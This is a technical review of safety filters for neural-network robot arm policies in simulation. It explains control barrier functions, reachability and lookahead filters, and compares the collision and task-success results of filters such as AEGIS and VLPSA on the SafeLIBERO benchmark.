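# Evaluating safety filters for learned robot manipulation policies in simulation

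## What a safety filter does and how a simulated trial of one is run

A safety filter sits between a robot's control policy and its motors. It checks the policy's proposed actions and changes, replaces or blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Researchers now use such filters on robot arms controlled by neural networks, and most of the published evidence on how well this works comes from simulation. In a simulated trial, researchers model the arm, the table and the objects in a physics program, run a task many times with and without the filter, and count successes and safety violations.

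A learned policy is a neural network, trained on demonstrations or by trial and error, that turns camera images and the robot's own state into robot actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that also takes a written instruction. Suppose a robot arm is given the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", and a milk carton stands between the two. The VLA takes in the images, the instruction and the arm's joint positions, and outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of actions. The robot executes some or all of them before it queries the policy again. In *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), each action consists of a velocity for the gripper, a rate of rotation, and a command to open or close the gripper. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) uses chunks of ten actions that cover half a second, and the robot executes five of them before the next query. The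 nominal action is the action the policy outputs, before any filter acts on it.

Nothing in this arrangement keeps the bowl away from the carton. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLPSA* that a VLA has no input that represents free space and no mechanism that enforces a safety constraint in scenes unlike its training data. If the demonstrations showed a clear table, the arm may well carry the bowl into the carton. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) sort safety methods into those that act while a system plans the task, those that shape the policy's action proposals, and those that act during execution. Safety filters belong to the last group. They don't change the network's weights, so a researcher can run the same policy with and without the filter and attribute the difference in results to the filter.

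### Changing an action, choosing another, or stopping

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter as having three parts: a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, and an intervention scheme that determines what happens when the monitor flags an action. Filters for robot arms differ considerably in their intervention schemes.

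Some filters override the policy by replacing its nominal action with a modified one, usually the closest action that passes the check. Near the carton, the gripper then slows down or slides sideways but keeps heading roughly where the policy sent it. A filter can do this one action at a time or over a whole chunk. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) proposes correcting the chunk as a unit, because separate corrections to successive actions tend to oscillate. Wilkinson and colleagues instead treat the chunk as a path for the arm to follow and run the filter more often than the policy, so it can respond to an obstacle that enters the scene between policy queries.

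Other filters sample several action chunks from the policy and send the robot one that a predictor rates as safe. This is possible with many VLAs because they are stochastic, so the same images yield a different chunk with a different random seed. The motion still comes from the policy, which is an advantage if the robot needs to continue the task, but this method cannot avoid a collision when every candidate runs into the carton.

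A filter can also reject the nominal action and then stop the robot or run a fallback, a fixed motion such as braking or lifting. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores the risk of each chunk before the robot executes it. If the score reaches a threshold, the robot retreats toward a reference position (in simulation, the start of the last accepted chunk) and queries the policy again with a new observation. Three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop. *SafeLoop* (2026) covers a wider range of responses to a flagged hazard, including halting, rolling back along the path already travelled and sampling a new action on the spot. Halting prevents the gripper from touching the carton but also prevents the robot from putting the bowl on the plate, so a trial has to record both contact and task completion.

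Any of these filters could avoid every collision by blocking every action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a perfect, or least-restrictive, filter as one that changes an action only if that action would take the robot out of the largest set of states from which it can remain safe. Real filters approximate this but block some harmless actions and allow some harmful ones, and much of evaluation involves measuring both errors.

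### The barrier filter

A barrier filter is an overriding filter built on a control barrier function, a function h(x) that assigns a number to every state x of the robot and its surroundings. The designer chooses h so that the safe set is exactly the states where h(x) ≥ 0. In the bowl task, h could be the clearance between the gripper and the carton, which is positive while they are apart and zero when they touch. Hu and colleagues enclose the gripper in one ellipsoid and the obstacle in another, and derive h from the distance between the ellipsoids.

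The robot stays safe as long as h never drops below zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: under mild conditions, a system cannot leave the set if h does not decrease at the boundary, where h = 0. This leaves open what the robot should do on its way there. A rule that h must never decrease anywhere would be safe, but it would forbid the gripper to approach anything at all. The condition now in use allows h to fall, at a rate that depends on how much of it is left:

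dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice multiplies h by a positive constant, which gives dh/dt ≥ −αh. Far from the carton, the right-hand side is strongly negative, so the gripper may approach fast. The permitted approach speed shrinks with h, and at h = 0 the gripper may not move any closer. If a controller satisfies the condition everywhere, the safe set is forward invariant, meaning that a robot that starts inside it stays inside. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot outside the set, where h is negative, the right-hand side becomes positive and h has to rise again.

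To turn this condition into a filter, the controller solves a small optimisation problem at every control step. With u for the action and u_nom for the nominal action, it finds the u that

minimises ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to dh/dt(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

This is a quadratic program because the objective is a squared distance and, for robots whose velocity depends linearly on the command, the constraint is linear in u. Wang and colleagues give a closed-form solution for a single constraint with no limits on u. Let a be dh/dt + αh under the nominal action. If a is zero or positive, the filter leaves the nominal action unchanged. If a is negative, the filter adds the smallest correction that brings dh/dt + αh up to zero, in the direction that raises h fastest.

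If the gripper moves straight toward the carton at closing speed v, and h is the clearance d, then dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes −v ≥ −αd, or v ≤ αd. Hu and colleagues use α = 10 per second, so at 2 cm of clearance the closing speed may not exceed 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 m/s. If the policy commands 0.3 m/s, the filter sends 0.2 m/s, the closest permitted action. At 5 cm the cap is 0.5 m/s, so the filter would leave the same command unchanged and start to reduce it only when the clearance fell below 3 cm.

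If the policy keeps commanding speeds above the cap, the gripper moves at the cap and the clearance decays as 0.02 × e^(−10t) metres, to about 7 mm after 0.1 seconds and 1 mm after 0.3 seconds, without ever reaching zero. A simulator that applies 20 actions per second holds each speed for 0.05 seconds, so the gripper covers half the remaining gap per step, which takes it from 2 cm to 1 cm, then to 5 mm. A larger α lets the arm brake later and harder, but too large a value allows contact within a single step. At α = 30 per second, the cap at 2 cm would be 0.6 m/s, and the gripper would travel 3 cm in one step at that speed.

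In three dimensions, the filter limits only the part of the velocity that points at the obstacle. If the gripper is also moving sideways at 0.1 m/s, the filter leaves that sideways motion unchanged, and it may carry the gripper around the carton. The mathematical guarantee assumes that h describes the real scene and that the arm moves as the model predicts, so a filter that places the carton 3 cm too far to the left protects the wrong area.

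### Reachability and lookahead

A clearance of 2 cm is no help to an arm that moves too fast to stop within it. The reachability value function takes this into account. For each state x it gives the smallest safety margin the robot would ever meet from there on if it did its best to avoid failure:

V(x) = max over all control sequences of the min over future time of l(x(t)),

where l is the margin at a given moment, for instance the clearance. Suppose the gripper is 2 cm from the carton at 0.5 m/s, can brake at no more than 5 m/s² and cannot swerve. It needs 0.5² / (2 × 5) = 0.025 m, or 2.5 cm, to stop. So V is −0.5 cm and a collision is already unavoidable, although nothing has touched yet. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest safe set that any filter could defend. A filter built on V can leave the policy alone until V falls to zero and then switch to the best escape motion. Wang and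 colleagues note that such switching restricts the policy least in principle but can make the motion erratic when the policy keeps driving the robot back to the boundary. The classical way to compute V is to solve an equation on a grid over all states, which is practical only when few variables describe the system. For larger problems researchers train neural networks to approximate it. A latent safety filter applies the idea inside a learned world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change under given actions, and judges future danger in that network's internal representation.

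A lookahead filter simulates the actions instead of relying on a precomputed function. In Bolla's version, the filter saves the simulator's state, runs the nominal chunk for its ten steps, notes any violation, and restores the saved state. If the chunk was clean, the robot executes it. Otherwise the filter simulates 15 more candidates from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also simulates two fallbacks, a straight lift and a lift away from the nearest object that is not part of the task, and runs one if it has fewer predicted violations. A half-second forecast cannot show a collision that becomes unavoidable now but happens a second later. Model predictive shielding, one of the methods reviewed in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), addresses this by simulating one interval of the nominal policy followed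 by a backup manoeuvre. It accepts the nominal action only if the whole path is safe and ends in a state where the robot can remain safe. This makes the filter somewhat too cautious, because it rejects a harmless action whenever the backup manoeuvre that would follow it fails, even if the policy would never have needed the backup.

### Running an episode

A simulated trial needs a physics engine, a program that uses shapes, masses, friction and motor commands to compute how everything moves in the next small time step and which bodies touch. The studies by Hu and colleagues, Wilkinson and colleagues, and Bolla use MuJoCo. A task suite runs on top of the engine and supplies the scenes, the instructions and the tests for success. LIBERO is a suite of tabletop tasks grouped into several families. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the item to pick up, Goal varies the command, and Long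 (also called LIBERO-10) chains several subgoals. RoboCasa simulates household tasks, such as setting up a mug at a coffee machine. The arm rarely has obstacles in its path in LIBERO's original scenes, so Hu and colleagues added some and named the result SafeLIBERO.

One run of a task is called an episode, or rollout. It starts from a fixed state that gives the position of every object and joint, which the researcher loads from a file or draws at random. A random seed, a number that makes the draw repeatable, fixes this layout. The policy's sampling noise is also random and needs a seed as well. In each cycle of the episode, the simulator renders the camera images, the policy outputs a chunk, the filter checks it, and the engine advances the scene one control step at a time until the next query. The program also tests the goal condition, such as whether the bowl rests on the plate, and logs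 contacts and displaced objects.

The episode ends when the goal condition holds or time runs out. Hu and colleagues allow 300 steps for the Spatial, Object and Goal families and 550 for Long, or 15 and 27.5 seconds of simulated time at 20 steps per second. A collision does not end an episode in their trials, so the arm can knock the carton over and still place the bowl on the plate.

The researcher then runs the same episode without the filter. Bolla pairs each filtered episode with an unfiltered one that has the same task, layout and sampling noise. If the simulation repeats exactly, the two runs are identical until the filter first changes an action, and every later difference results from that change. This kind of comparison is largely limited to simulation, because nobody can put the carton back on a physical table to within a fraction of a millimetre. Even in simulation, the runs need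 careful matching. In the RoboCasa trials, the unfiltered run also computed the lookahead but ignored its output, and the analysis kept only the 107 of 150 pairs in which both runs began with the same decision.

A simulator also provides privileged state: the exact position of every object and every contact, which a physical robot would have to estimate from its sensors. Using it to score episodes does no harm, but some researchers also feed it to the filter. Wilkinson and colleagues give the filters in their comparison the identity of the obstacle, which the original method got from a vision-language model, and Bolla's lookahead copies the entire state of the scene. Such a trial tests the filter's decision rule with some or all perception errors removed, so the same rule may do much worse when its input comes from cameras.

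### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Each episode either meets its goal condition or does not, and either contains at least one counted violation or contains none. That gives four outcomes:

| | Goal condition met | Goal condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| No counted violation | Safe success | Safe failure |
| At least one counted violation | Unsafe success | Unsafe failure |

In the bowl task, an episode is a safe success if the arm puts the bowl on the plate and leaves the carton untouched. It is an unsafe success if the bowl reaches the plate but the carton ends up on its side. If the arm hovers in front of the carton until time runs out, the episode is a safe failure, and if it hits the carton and drops the bowl, the episode is an unsafe failure. A violation is counted only if the researchers defined it and set a threshold for it.

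The usual rates are sums over this table. Take an invented set of 100 episodes with 40 safe successes, 25 unsafe successes, 20 safe failures and 15 unsafe failures:

- The task success rate counts every episode that meets its goal, safe or not: 40 + 25 = 65%.
- The collision rate counts every episode with at least one counted collision. If collisions are the only violations in the count, it is 25 + 15 = 40%. The collision avoidance rate is the remainder, 60%.
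- The safe-success rate counts only the episodes that are both safe and successful: 40%. *CarryOn* (2026) uses the name violation-free task success for this quantity.

The safe-success rate cannbe calculated from the task-success and collision-avoidance rates alone. If a robot succeeds in 65% of episodes and avoids collisions in 60%, it does both in at least 65 + 60 − 100 = 25% of episodes and at most 60%. A paper that reports only the first two rates therefore does not show how often the robot completed the task without a collision. The avoidance rate alone is even less informative, because a filter that freezes the arm at the start of every episode may score 100% on it even though every episode is a safe failure.

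The intervention rate is the share of decisions at which the robot executes something other than the nominal action. It cannot be calculated from the four outcomes, so the researcher has to log each decision and can then break the rate down by outcome. Frequent interventions in safe failures suggest that the filter kept the robot from finishing. If the same episode was safe without the filter, that suggests many of the interventions in it were unnecessary. Counting episodes with any intervention, rather than individual decisions, can give a much higher rate. In a 300-step episode with a query every five steps, a single override is one of 60 decisions, or 1.7%, but the whole episode would count as one with an intervention.

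With paired episodes, evaluators can also count how many unsafe episodes the filter makes safe and how many safe ones it makes unsafe, for instance when a detour around the carton sweeps a glass off the table. Over 100 episodes, a filter that makes 12 safe and 2 unsafe raises the share of safe episodes by 10 points, the same as one that makes 10 safe and none unsafe.

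## Static-obstacle trials in SafeLIBERO and how collisions are counted

Several research groups have tested safety filters on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles that Hu and colleagues released in December 2025. It contains 16 LIBERO tasks, four each from the Spatial, Object, Goal and Long families, with everyday objects such as a milk carton or a wine bottle as obstacles. Each task has a Level I version, where the obstacle stands near the item the robot has to pick up, and a Level II version, where it stands in the robot's path. With 50 random layouts for each of the 32 scenarios, a complete trial has 1,600 episodes. The obstacles move only if something pushes them.

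The usual test policy is a version of Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 trained on LIBERO. Without a safety filter, it collides with the obstacle in roughly four out of five SafeLIBERO episodes.

### AEGIS, a barrier around one obstacle

AEGIS is the barrier filter that Hu and colleagues published with the benchmark. A vision-language model takes the camera image and the instruction and identifies the one object most likely to cause a collision. A detector locates that object, depth cameras convert it into a cloud of 3D points, and the program fits the smallest ellipsoid around them. The barrier then keeps this ellipsoid apart from the ellipsoid around the gripper. AEGIS does not constrain the forearm or model the item in the gripper.

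Hu and colleagues obtained these results with π0.5 when the policy could both move and rotate the gripper:

| Task family | Avoidance, no filter | Avoidance, AEGIS | Task success, no filter | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
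| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Although the filter only restricts the policy, it makes the policy succeed more often. Hu and colleagues explain that an obstacle the arm has knocked over often hides the target, especially in the Object family at Level I. Scene-by-scene figures in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) support this. The figures come from a second set of trials by Hu and colleagues, in which the policy could move the gripper but not rotate it. In two of the four Object scenes at Level I, π0.5 succeeded in 6% and 0% of episodes without a filter, and in 92% and 74% with AEGIS. These two scenes out of 32 account for 29% of the filter's total gain in task success in those trials.

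In the scene with 92% success, AEGIS avoided a collision in only 32% of episodes, so at least 60% of episodes were unsafe successes. The filter helped the robot complete the task without preventing contact, perhaps because it made the collisions less forceful.

The Long family is the exception in the table, with task success down by 8 points. Hu and colleagues observe that the filter can push the gripper into positions rarely found in the training data, such as unusually high ones, and that the policy then fails to return to its goal. This has more chances to happen in a task with two placements. But when the policy could not rotate the gripper, AEGIS raised success on Long from 35.8% to 43.8%. Success with the filter was similar in the two settings (46.3% with rotation and 43.8% without), while success without the filter differed widely, so the filter's apparent effect on Long tasks depends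 largely on how well the policy performs without it.

A filter has fewer collisions to prevent when the policy already avoids most obstacles. *SafeDojo* (2026), which is mainly about training VLAs inside a learned world model, also tests AEGIS on another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, that had been fine-tuned on collision-free SafeLIBERO demonstrations. Averaged over the 16 tasks, AEGIS raised avoidance from 63.9% to 81.5% at Level I and from 70.6% to 88.5% at Level II. But it lowered task success from 52.1% at both levels to 32.4% at Level I and 33.1% at Level II, and safe success fell by 10.5 and 12.9 points, respectively.

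Part of this drop may come from unequal time limits. In two Long scenes where AEGIS never succeeded, its episodes averaged exactly 500 steps, which implies a limit of 500. The unfiltered policy averaged 532 steps in one of those scenes, so its limit must have been higher. Without the Long family, task success still falls from 54.5% to 38.8% at Level I and from 60.7% to 40.2% at Level II. The ten-point gain that Hu and colleagues report is therefore for AEGIS combined with π0.5 and may not carry over to other policies.

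### VLPSA, a barrier for the whole arm and the held object

VLPSA, the filter by Wilkinson and colleagues, protects more of the robot and takes every obstacle into account. It divides the workspace into small cells and marks the occupied ones. In the free space between them it solves Poisson's equation,

∇²h = f, with f < 0, and h = 0 on every obstacle surface.

The solution h is smooth, positive in free space and zero at the surfaces, so a single function can serve as the barrier for obstacles of any shape. The filter spreads sample points over the arm and imposes the barrier condition at each one. It also enlarges the obstacles by the spacing of the points, so that the parts of the arm between points cannot touch anything. When the gripper closes on an item, VLPSA adds points on a volume that encloses the item and then treats the item as part of the arm.

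Wilkinson and colleagues compared VLPSA with π0.5 and AEGIS, both of which they reran. They also tested VLPSA without the extra points on the held object. The safe-failure column below is avoidance minus safe success.

| | Avoidance | Task success | Safe success | Safe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| VLPSA, held object unprotected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% | 38.7% |
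| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% | 39.1% |

VLPSA collided in 8.8% of episodes and AEGIS in 27.0%, but VLPSA did not complete more tasks safely. AEGIS's safe success rate was 2.3 points higher, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. VLPSA had fewer unsafe successes (3.4% against 13.7%) and about twice as many safe failures. Wilkinson and colleagues describe episodes in which the filter moved the arm off its path and the policy then reached for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In others, the arm was holding an item and needed a long detour that the policy did not plan.

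Results also differ widely between task families, which the averages don't show. On Long tasks, VLPSA's safe-success rate was 50.2% and AEGIS's was 26.0%. AEGIS led on Goal tasks, by 76.8% to 53.2%, and also on Object tasks. A researcher who tested only Long tasks would therefore rank the two filters differently from one who tested only Goal tasks.

Most of VLPSA's 18.2-percentage-point lead over AEGIS in avoidance comes from the extra points for the held object. Without them, avoidance drops by 14.5 percentage points. Task success barely changes, but 14.2% of episodes are then unsafe successes. A bowl that sticks out below the gripper can push the carton aside even if the arm avoids it. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the obstacles in SafeLIBERO are mostly a hazard to the end of the arm, so the benchmark barely tests protection of the elbow or upper arm.

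### Correcting the chunk while the policy generates it

AEGIS corrects each action just before the robot executes it. English and colleagues intervene earlier, while π0.5 is still producing the chunk. The policy uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a chunk of ten actions. After each refinement step, the filter adds up the planned movements to predict where the gripper will be after every action. It then calculates B_j, the predicted clearance after action j minus a margin of 1 cm, and requires

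B_j ≥ (1 − γ) B_{j−1}, with γ = 0.9.

Each action may therefore use up at most 90% of the clearance that remains above the margin. If any action in the chunk breaks this rule, a solver finds the smallest change to the ten actions that makes them all comply, and the policy continues refining from the corrected chunk. The robot can start to swerve several actions before it reaches the obstacle, and the policy has a chance to adjust the rest of its motion to the detour.

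English and colleagues report 82.8% avoidance and 81.6% task success for their filter, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. The AEGIS figures match those Hu and colleagues obtained without gripper rotation. The largest difference is on Long tasks, where success is 76.8% with the new filter and 43.8% with AEGIS. Early correction may explain this, but the two filters ran under different conditions. English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator, whereas AEGIS had to find the obstacle in camera images, which alone could account for a 5-point difference in avoidance.

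In five Goal and Object scenes, their episodes also averaged more than the 300 steps that Hu and colleagues allowed, and in one they averaged 484. Some of their successes may therefore have come after AEGIS would have run out of time. They give no safe-success rate, though their two averages imply at least 64.4%. This is higher than AEGIS or VLPSA achieved in the trials by Wilkinson and colleagues, but a fair comparison would need the same time limits and obstacle information.

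### One filter under three protocols

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a third set of AEGIS results. Three groups have now run AEGIS on π0.5 in the same 32 scenarios, so comparing their results shows how much those results depend on the protocol.

| | Hu and colleagues | Wilkinson and colleagues | Agarwal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, no filter | 17.1% | 23.1% | 16.6% |
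| Avoidance, AEGIS | 68.9% | 73.0% | 69.3% |
| Task success, no filter | 57.8% | 49.1% | 60.0% |
| Task success, AEGIS | 67.5% | 68.1% | 64.9% |
| Safe success, no filter | not reported | 18.3% | 15.1% |
| Safe success, AEGIS | not reported | 54.4% | 49.8% |
| Source of the obstacle's name | GLM-4.5V model | simulator | Qwen3-VL model |
| Control rate | 20 per second | 100 per second | 20 per second |
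| Collision rule | obstacle moves more than 1 mm | visible shapes overlap, or obstacle moves without recorded contact | obstacle moves more than 1 mm |

Agarwal used the published code and collision rule but replaced the model that names the obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues took the obstacle's name from the simulator, ran every controller at 100 steps per second, slightly adjusted the test for task success, and wrote a new collision check.

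AEGIS improves avoidance by nearly the same amount in all three cases (51.8, 49.9 and 52.7 points). It improves task success by 9.7 points in the original trials, 19.0 in those by Wilkinson and colleagues and 4.9 in Agarwal's. Most of this variation comes from the runs without a filter, where success ranges from 49.1% to 60.0%, while with AEGIS it stays between 64.9% and 68.1%. The source of the obstacle's name cannot explain the differences between the unfiltered runs, because π0.5 on its own does not use that name. The success test, the control rate and chance remain possible causes. It is reasonable to conclude that AEGIS prevents most of π0.5's collisions in these scenes, but how much it improves task success is much less certain.

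The three groups agree on avoidance, but they all used the same scenes and policy, so their results cannot show how AEGIS would perform with other furniture, obstacles or robots.

### The same success rate with different outcomes

Agarwal's filter, the multi-link shield, builds on AEGIS. It finds the obstacle the same way and applies the barrier condition to five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. It can also track a moving obstacle, though this brings no measured benefit in static scenes. The comparison also includes OSCBF, a filter by Morton and Pavone that represents the robot as a set of spheres and corrects joint torques.

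Agarwal reports a collision rate, a task success rate and a safe-success rate for every filter, and these three are enough to calculate all four outcomes. For π0.5 without a filter they are 83.44%, 60.00% and 15.06%. Unsafe success is then 60.00 − 15.06 = 44.94%. The remaining collisions are unsafe failures, 83.44 − 44.94 = 38.50%, and safe failures make up the last 1.50%. The same steps give the other columns:

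| Outcome | No filter | OSCBF | AEGIS | Multi-link shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 15.06% | 27.88% | 49.75% | 51.69% |
| Unsafe success | 44.94% | 32.68% | 15.13% | 8.62% |
| Safe failure | 1.50% | 5.24% | 19.50% | 21.31% |
| Unsafe failure | 38.50% | 34.20% | 15.62% | 18.38% |
| Task success (first two rows) | 60.00% | 60.56% | 64.88% | 60.31% |

Out of 1,600 episodes, π0.5 completed the task in 960 without a filter and in 965 with the multi-link shield. Task success alone doesn't show the shield's effect. The obstacle had moved in 719 of the 960 unfiltered successes (75%), compared with 138 of the 965 successes with the shield (14%).

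With the shield, the number of episodes with a collision fell by 903, from 1,335 to 432. On net, safe successes rose by 586, and safe failures, in which the robot avoided a collision but did not finish the task, rose by 317. Without paired outcomes, it is unclear how many of those 317 would have been unsafe failures without the shield, in which case the shield did not reduce task success, and how many would have been unsafe successes.

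In a more controlled comparison, Agarwal isolated the effect of guarding more of the arm by running the filter with protection for the gripper only and then for the gripper, wrist and forearm, with the same perception and controller. The collision rate fell from 31.31% to 25.19%. Unsafe successes fell by 5.3 points and safe failures rose by 4.8, while safe success rose by only 1.3 points. The changes in task success and safe success were not statistically significant. The same pattern appears on a larger scale when VLPSA is compared with AEGIS. In both comparisons, protecting more of the robot mostly replaced tasks completed with a collision with tasks left unfinished without one. Whether that is an improvement depends on the setting, since leaving a task unfinished is better than hitting a glass of hot water but perhaps worse than hitting an empty carton.

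OSCBF's collision rate of 66.88% is weak evidence about filters that work on joint torques in general. Agarwal used OSCBF's published settings without tuning, and its spheres don't reach the open fingertips, whereas the ellipsoids of AEGIS and the multi-link shield enclose the whole gripper with a margin. In one of his moving-obstacle tests, OSCBF did about as well as the shield once he enclosed the obstacle in a sphere. The size of the safety margin seems to matter at least as much here as the type of filter.

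### What counts as a collision

SafeLIBERO's published scoring code detects collisions by measuring how far the designated obstacle has moved, not by checking for contact. It adds up the obstacle's displacement from its starting position along each of the three axes, and the episode counts as a collision if the sum exceeds 1 mm at any step. This sum can be larger than the straight-line distance moved. For example, a shift of 0.4 mm along each axis counts as a collision because the sum is 1.2 mm, although the obstacle has moved only about 0.7 mm. All sums above 1 mm are scored the same, so the result doesn't distinguish a barely visible nudge from a violent impact.

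To test whether the strict threshold affects the results, Agarwal replayed the recorded actions of several configurations and rescored them with a 10 mm threshold. Without a filter, the median displacement was 147.7 mm and more than 90% of collisions exceeded 10 mm, so unfiltered π0.5 would still have a collision rate above 75%. When the filter guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm, the median displacement in the remaining collisions was 32.5 mm. Filtering therefore makes collisions both rarer and milder, but the collision rate measures only how often they occur. The advantage of guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper shrank from 6.12 to 5.12 points at the higher threshold, so most of it does not come from tiny nudges.

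Another option is to count only episodes in which the simulator records contact between the robot and the obstacle. Agarwal gives these rates for his trials with moving obstacles, though not for the static ones:

| | Obstacle displaced by more than 1 mm | Recorded contact with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no filter | 65.62% | 53.85% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 31.86% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 23.61% |
| Multi-link shield | 27.27% | 13.17% |

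Counting only collisions with robot contact keeps the ranking the same but makes the filters look better. Of the episodes that the displacement rule flags, 82% include robot contact when there is no filter and 48% when the multi-link shield is active, so the shield's relative reduction in collisions grows from 58% to 76%. However, a contact rule misses collisions caused by held objects, such as when a bowl the robot is holding pushes the carton over. VLPSA's results without held-object protection suggest that such cases are common in SafeLIBERO.

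MuJoCo can also report contact between objects that are visibly apart, because it calculates contact using simplified shapes that can extend beyond the objects in the rendered image. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore checked whether the visible shapes overlapped. They report that 89% of the unfiltered policy's collisions passed this check, but only 41% of VLPSA's did. They counted the collisions that passed, plus a smaller number of episodes in which the obstacle moved although MuJoCo had recorded no contact.

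The choice matters because a good filter brings the arm close to obstacles without touching them, which is where the invisible shapes produce false contacts. If the two percentages apply to all the collisions that Wilkinson and colleagues first detected, the collision rates before the check would have been roughly 86% without a filter and 21% with VLPSA, compared with the reported 77% and 9%. A physical carton has no invisible shell, which supports the correction, but contact with the shell does push objects around in the simulator and can alter the rest of the episode. Because the correction also favours the filter they designed, Wilkinson and colleagues scored all the episodes again with the original 1 mm rule, and every statistically clear difference between the methods remained. VLPSA even moved slightly ahead of AEGIS in overall safe success, though by less than the statistical uncertainty.

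Each of these rules can be applied to one obstacle or to the whole scene. The original code checks only the designated obstacle, which is the one object AEGIS is meant to avoid. If the arm swerves around the carton and knocks over a bottle behind it, the score does not change. *WBAG* (2026) applies the displacement rule to every object that the arm has no need to touch, which excludes targets, goals and supports. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which introduces a filter based on the policy's own visual attention, counts contact with any obstacle other than the target. Avoidance rates from these two papers are therefore not directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, even though the scenes come from the same benchmark.

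The rates so far don't depend on how long a contact lasts, but *SafeDojo* also reports the average number of simulation steps per episode that the robot spends in contact with an obstacle. In one Level I scene, where the robot moves a bowl from a cabinet to a plate, AEGIS reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 76% to 34%, but the average time in contact rose from 21.7 to 47.7 steps. If all the contact occurred in episodes counted as collisions, those episodes averaged about 29 steps of contact without AEGIS and 140 with it.

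## What the safety proofs assume, and experiments that relax each assumption

Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS keeps the gripper from touching the obstacle, but in their trials the obstacle moved in 31% of episodes. Both results can be right because the proof covers an idealised robot and scene. It shows that a system that starts in the safe set stays there if certain conditions hold. Other experiments have relaxed several of these conditions separately, which gives a rough idea of how many collisions come from violating each one.

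### Two theorems about barrier filters

Theorem 1 of Hu and colleagues concerns one gripper and one obstacle. They assume that the vision-language model has picked the right object, that the cleaned-up 3D point cloud represents all of it, and that the two fitted ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The episode starts with the ellipsoids apart, so h is positive. The quadratic program enforces dh/dt ≥ −αh at every moment, so by Nagumo's theorem h never becomes negative and the ellipsoids never overlap. The gripper and obstacle inside them therefore never touch.

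The last step fails if part of either object sticks out of its ellipsoid, and AEGIS's processing of its camera data makes that quite likely. Before fitting the obstacle's ellipsoid, AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the point cloud to remove stray measurements. If few points are stray, most of the discarded ones belong to the obstacle. On a bottle, they would come from the neck and the base. Hu and colleagues list overly aggressive point filtering among the causes of the remaining collisions, along with misidentified obstacles, inaccurate localisation and contact by parts of the arm that the barrier does not constrain.

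They also plot h as the robot approaches an obstacle and find that h falls but stays positive. This is good evidence that the solver enforces the barrier condition, but weak evidence that the gripper and the obstacle stayed apart, because the program calculates h from the fitted ellipsoids. If a bottle's neck protruded from its ellipsoid, the gripper could hit it while h was still positive.

Wilkinson and colleagues extend the guarantee to an object in the gripper. Their Proposition 1 requires that the object stay rigidly fixed to the gripper and fit inside a bounding volume of constant shape. Sample points must cover the surface of this volume at least as densely as they cover the arm, and the volume must be clear of obstacles at the moment of grasp. If the filter then enforces the barrier condition at every sample point, neither the arm nor the held object hits anything. The proof relies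 on rigid motion preserving the spacing between points on the volume, so enlarging the obstacles by that spacing still protects the surface between the points.

In a pick-and-place task, the requirement of a clear volume fails at the outset. A bowl that the robot is about to lift rests on the table, so its bounding volume touches or overlaps occupied space. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark and point out that the barrier condition still drives the system toward the safe set. Integrating the condition gives

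h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt).

If h were a distance and α were 10 per second, an overlap of 10 mm would shrink to at most 1.4 mm after 0.2 seconds. But the bound on the right never reaches zero, so it doesn't give a time by which the bowl must be clear. The proposition therefore applies only once the bowl is in the air, and only if it doesn't slip.

### Which conditions a simulator meets

A simulator meets some of the conditions by construction and can meet others if the researcher gives the filter privileged state:

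| Condition | Does it hold in a simulated trial? |
|---|---|
| The episode starts in the safe set | Usually for the arm, but not for an object at pick-up |
| The filter has the right obstacle and encloses all of it | Yes, if the researcher supplies its identity and exact shape. Rendered camera images leave room for wrong names and hidden surfaces |
| The model includes every moving part and any held object | Depends on the filter |
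| The filter has the exact state of the robot and the obstacle | Yes for the robot. For the obstacle, only with privileged state |
| The arm moves as commanded | Approximately in free space, often not during contact |
| Some action satisfies every constraint at each step | Depends on the filter and the scene |
| The filter acts continuously | No, because the simulator and the controller advance in steps |

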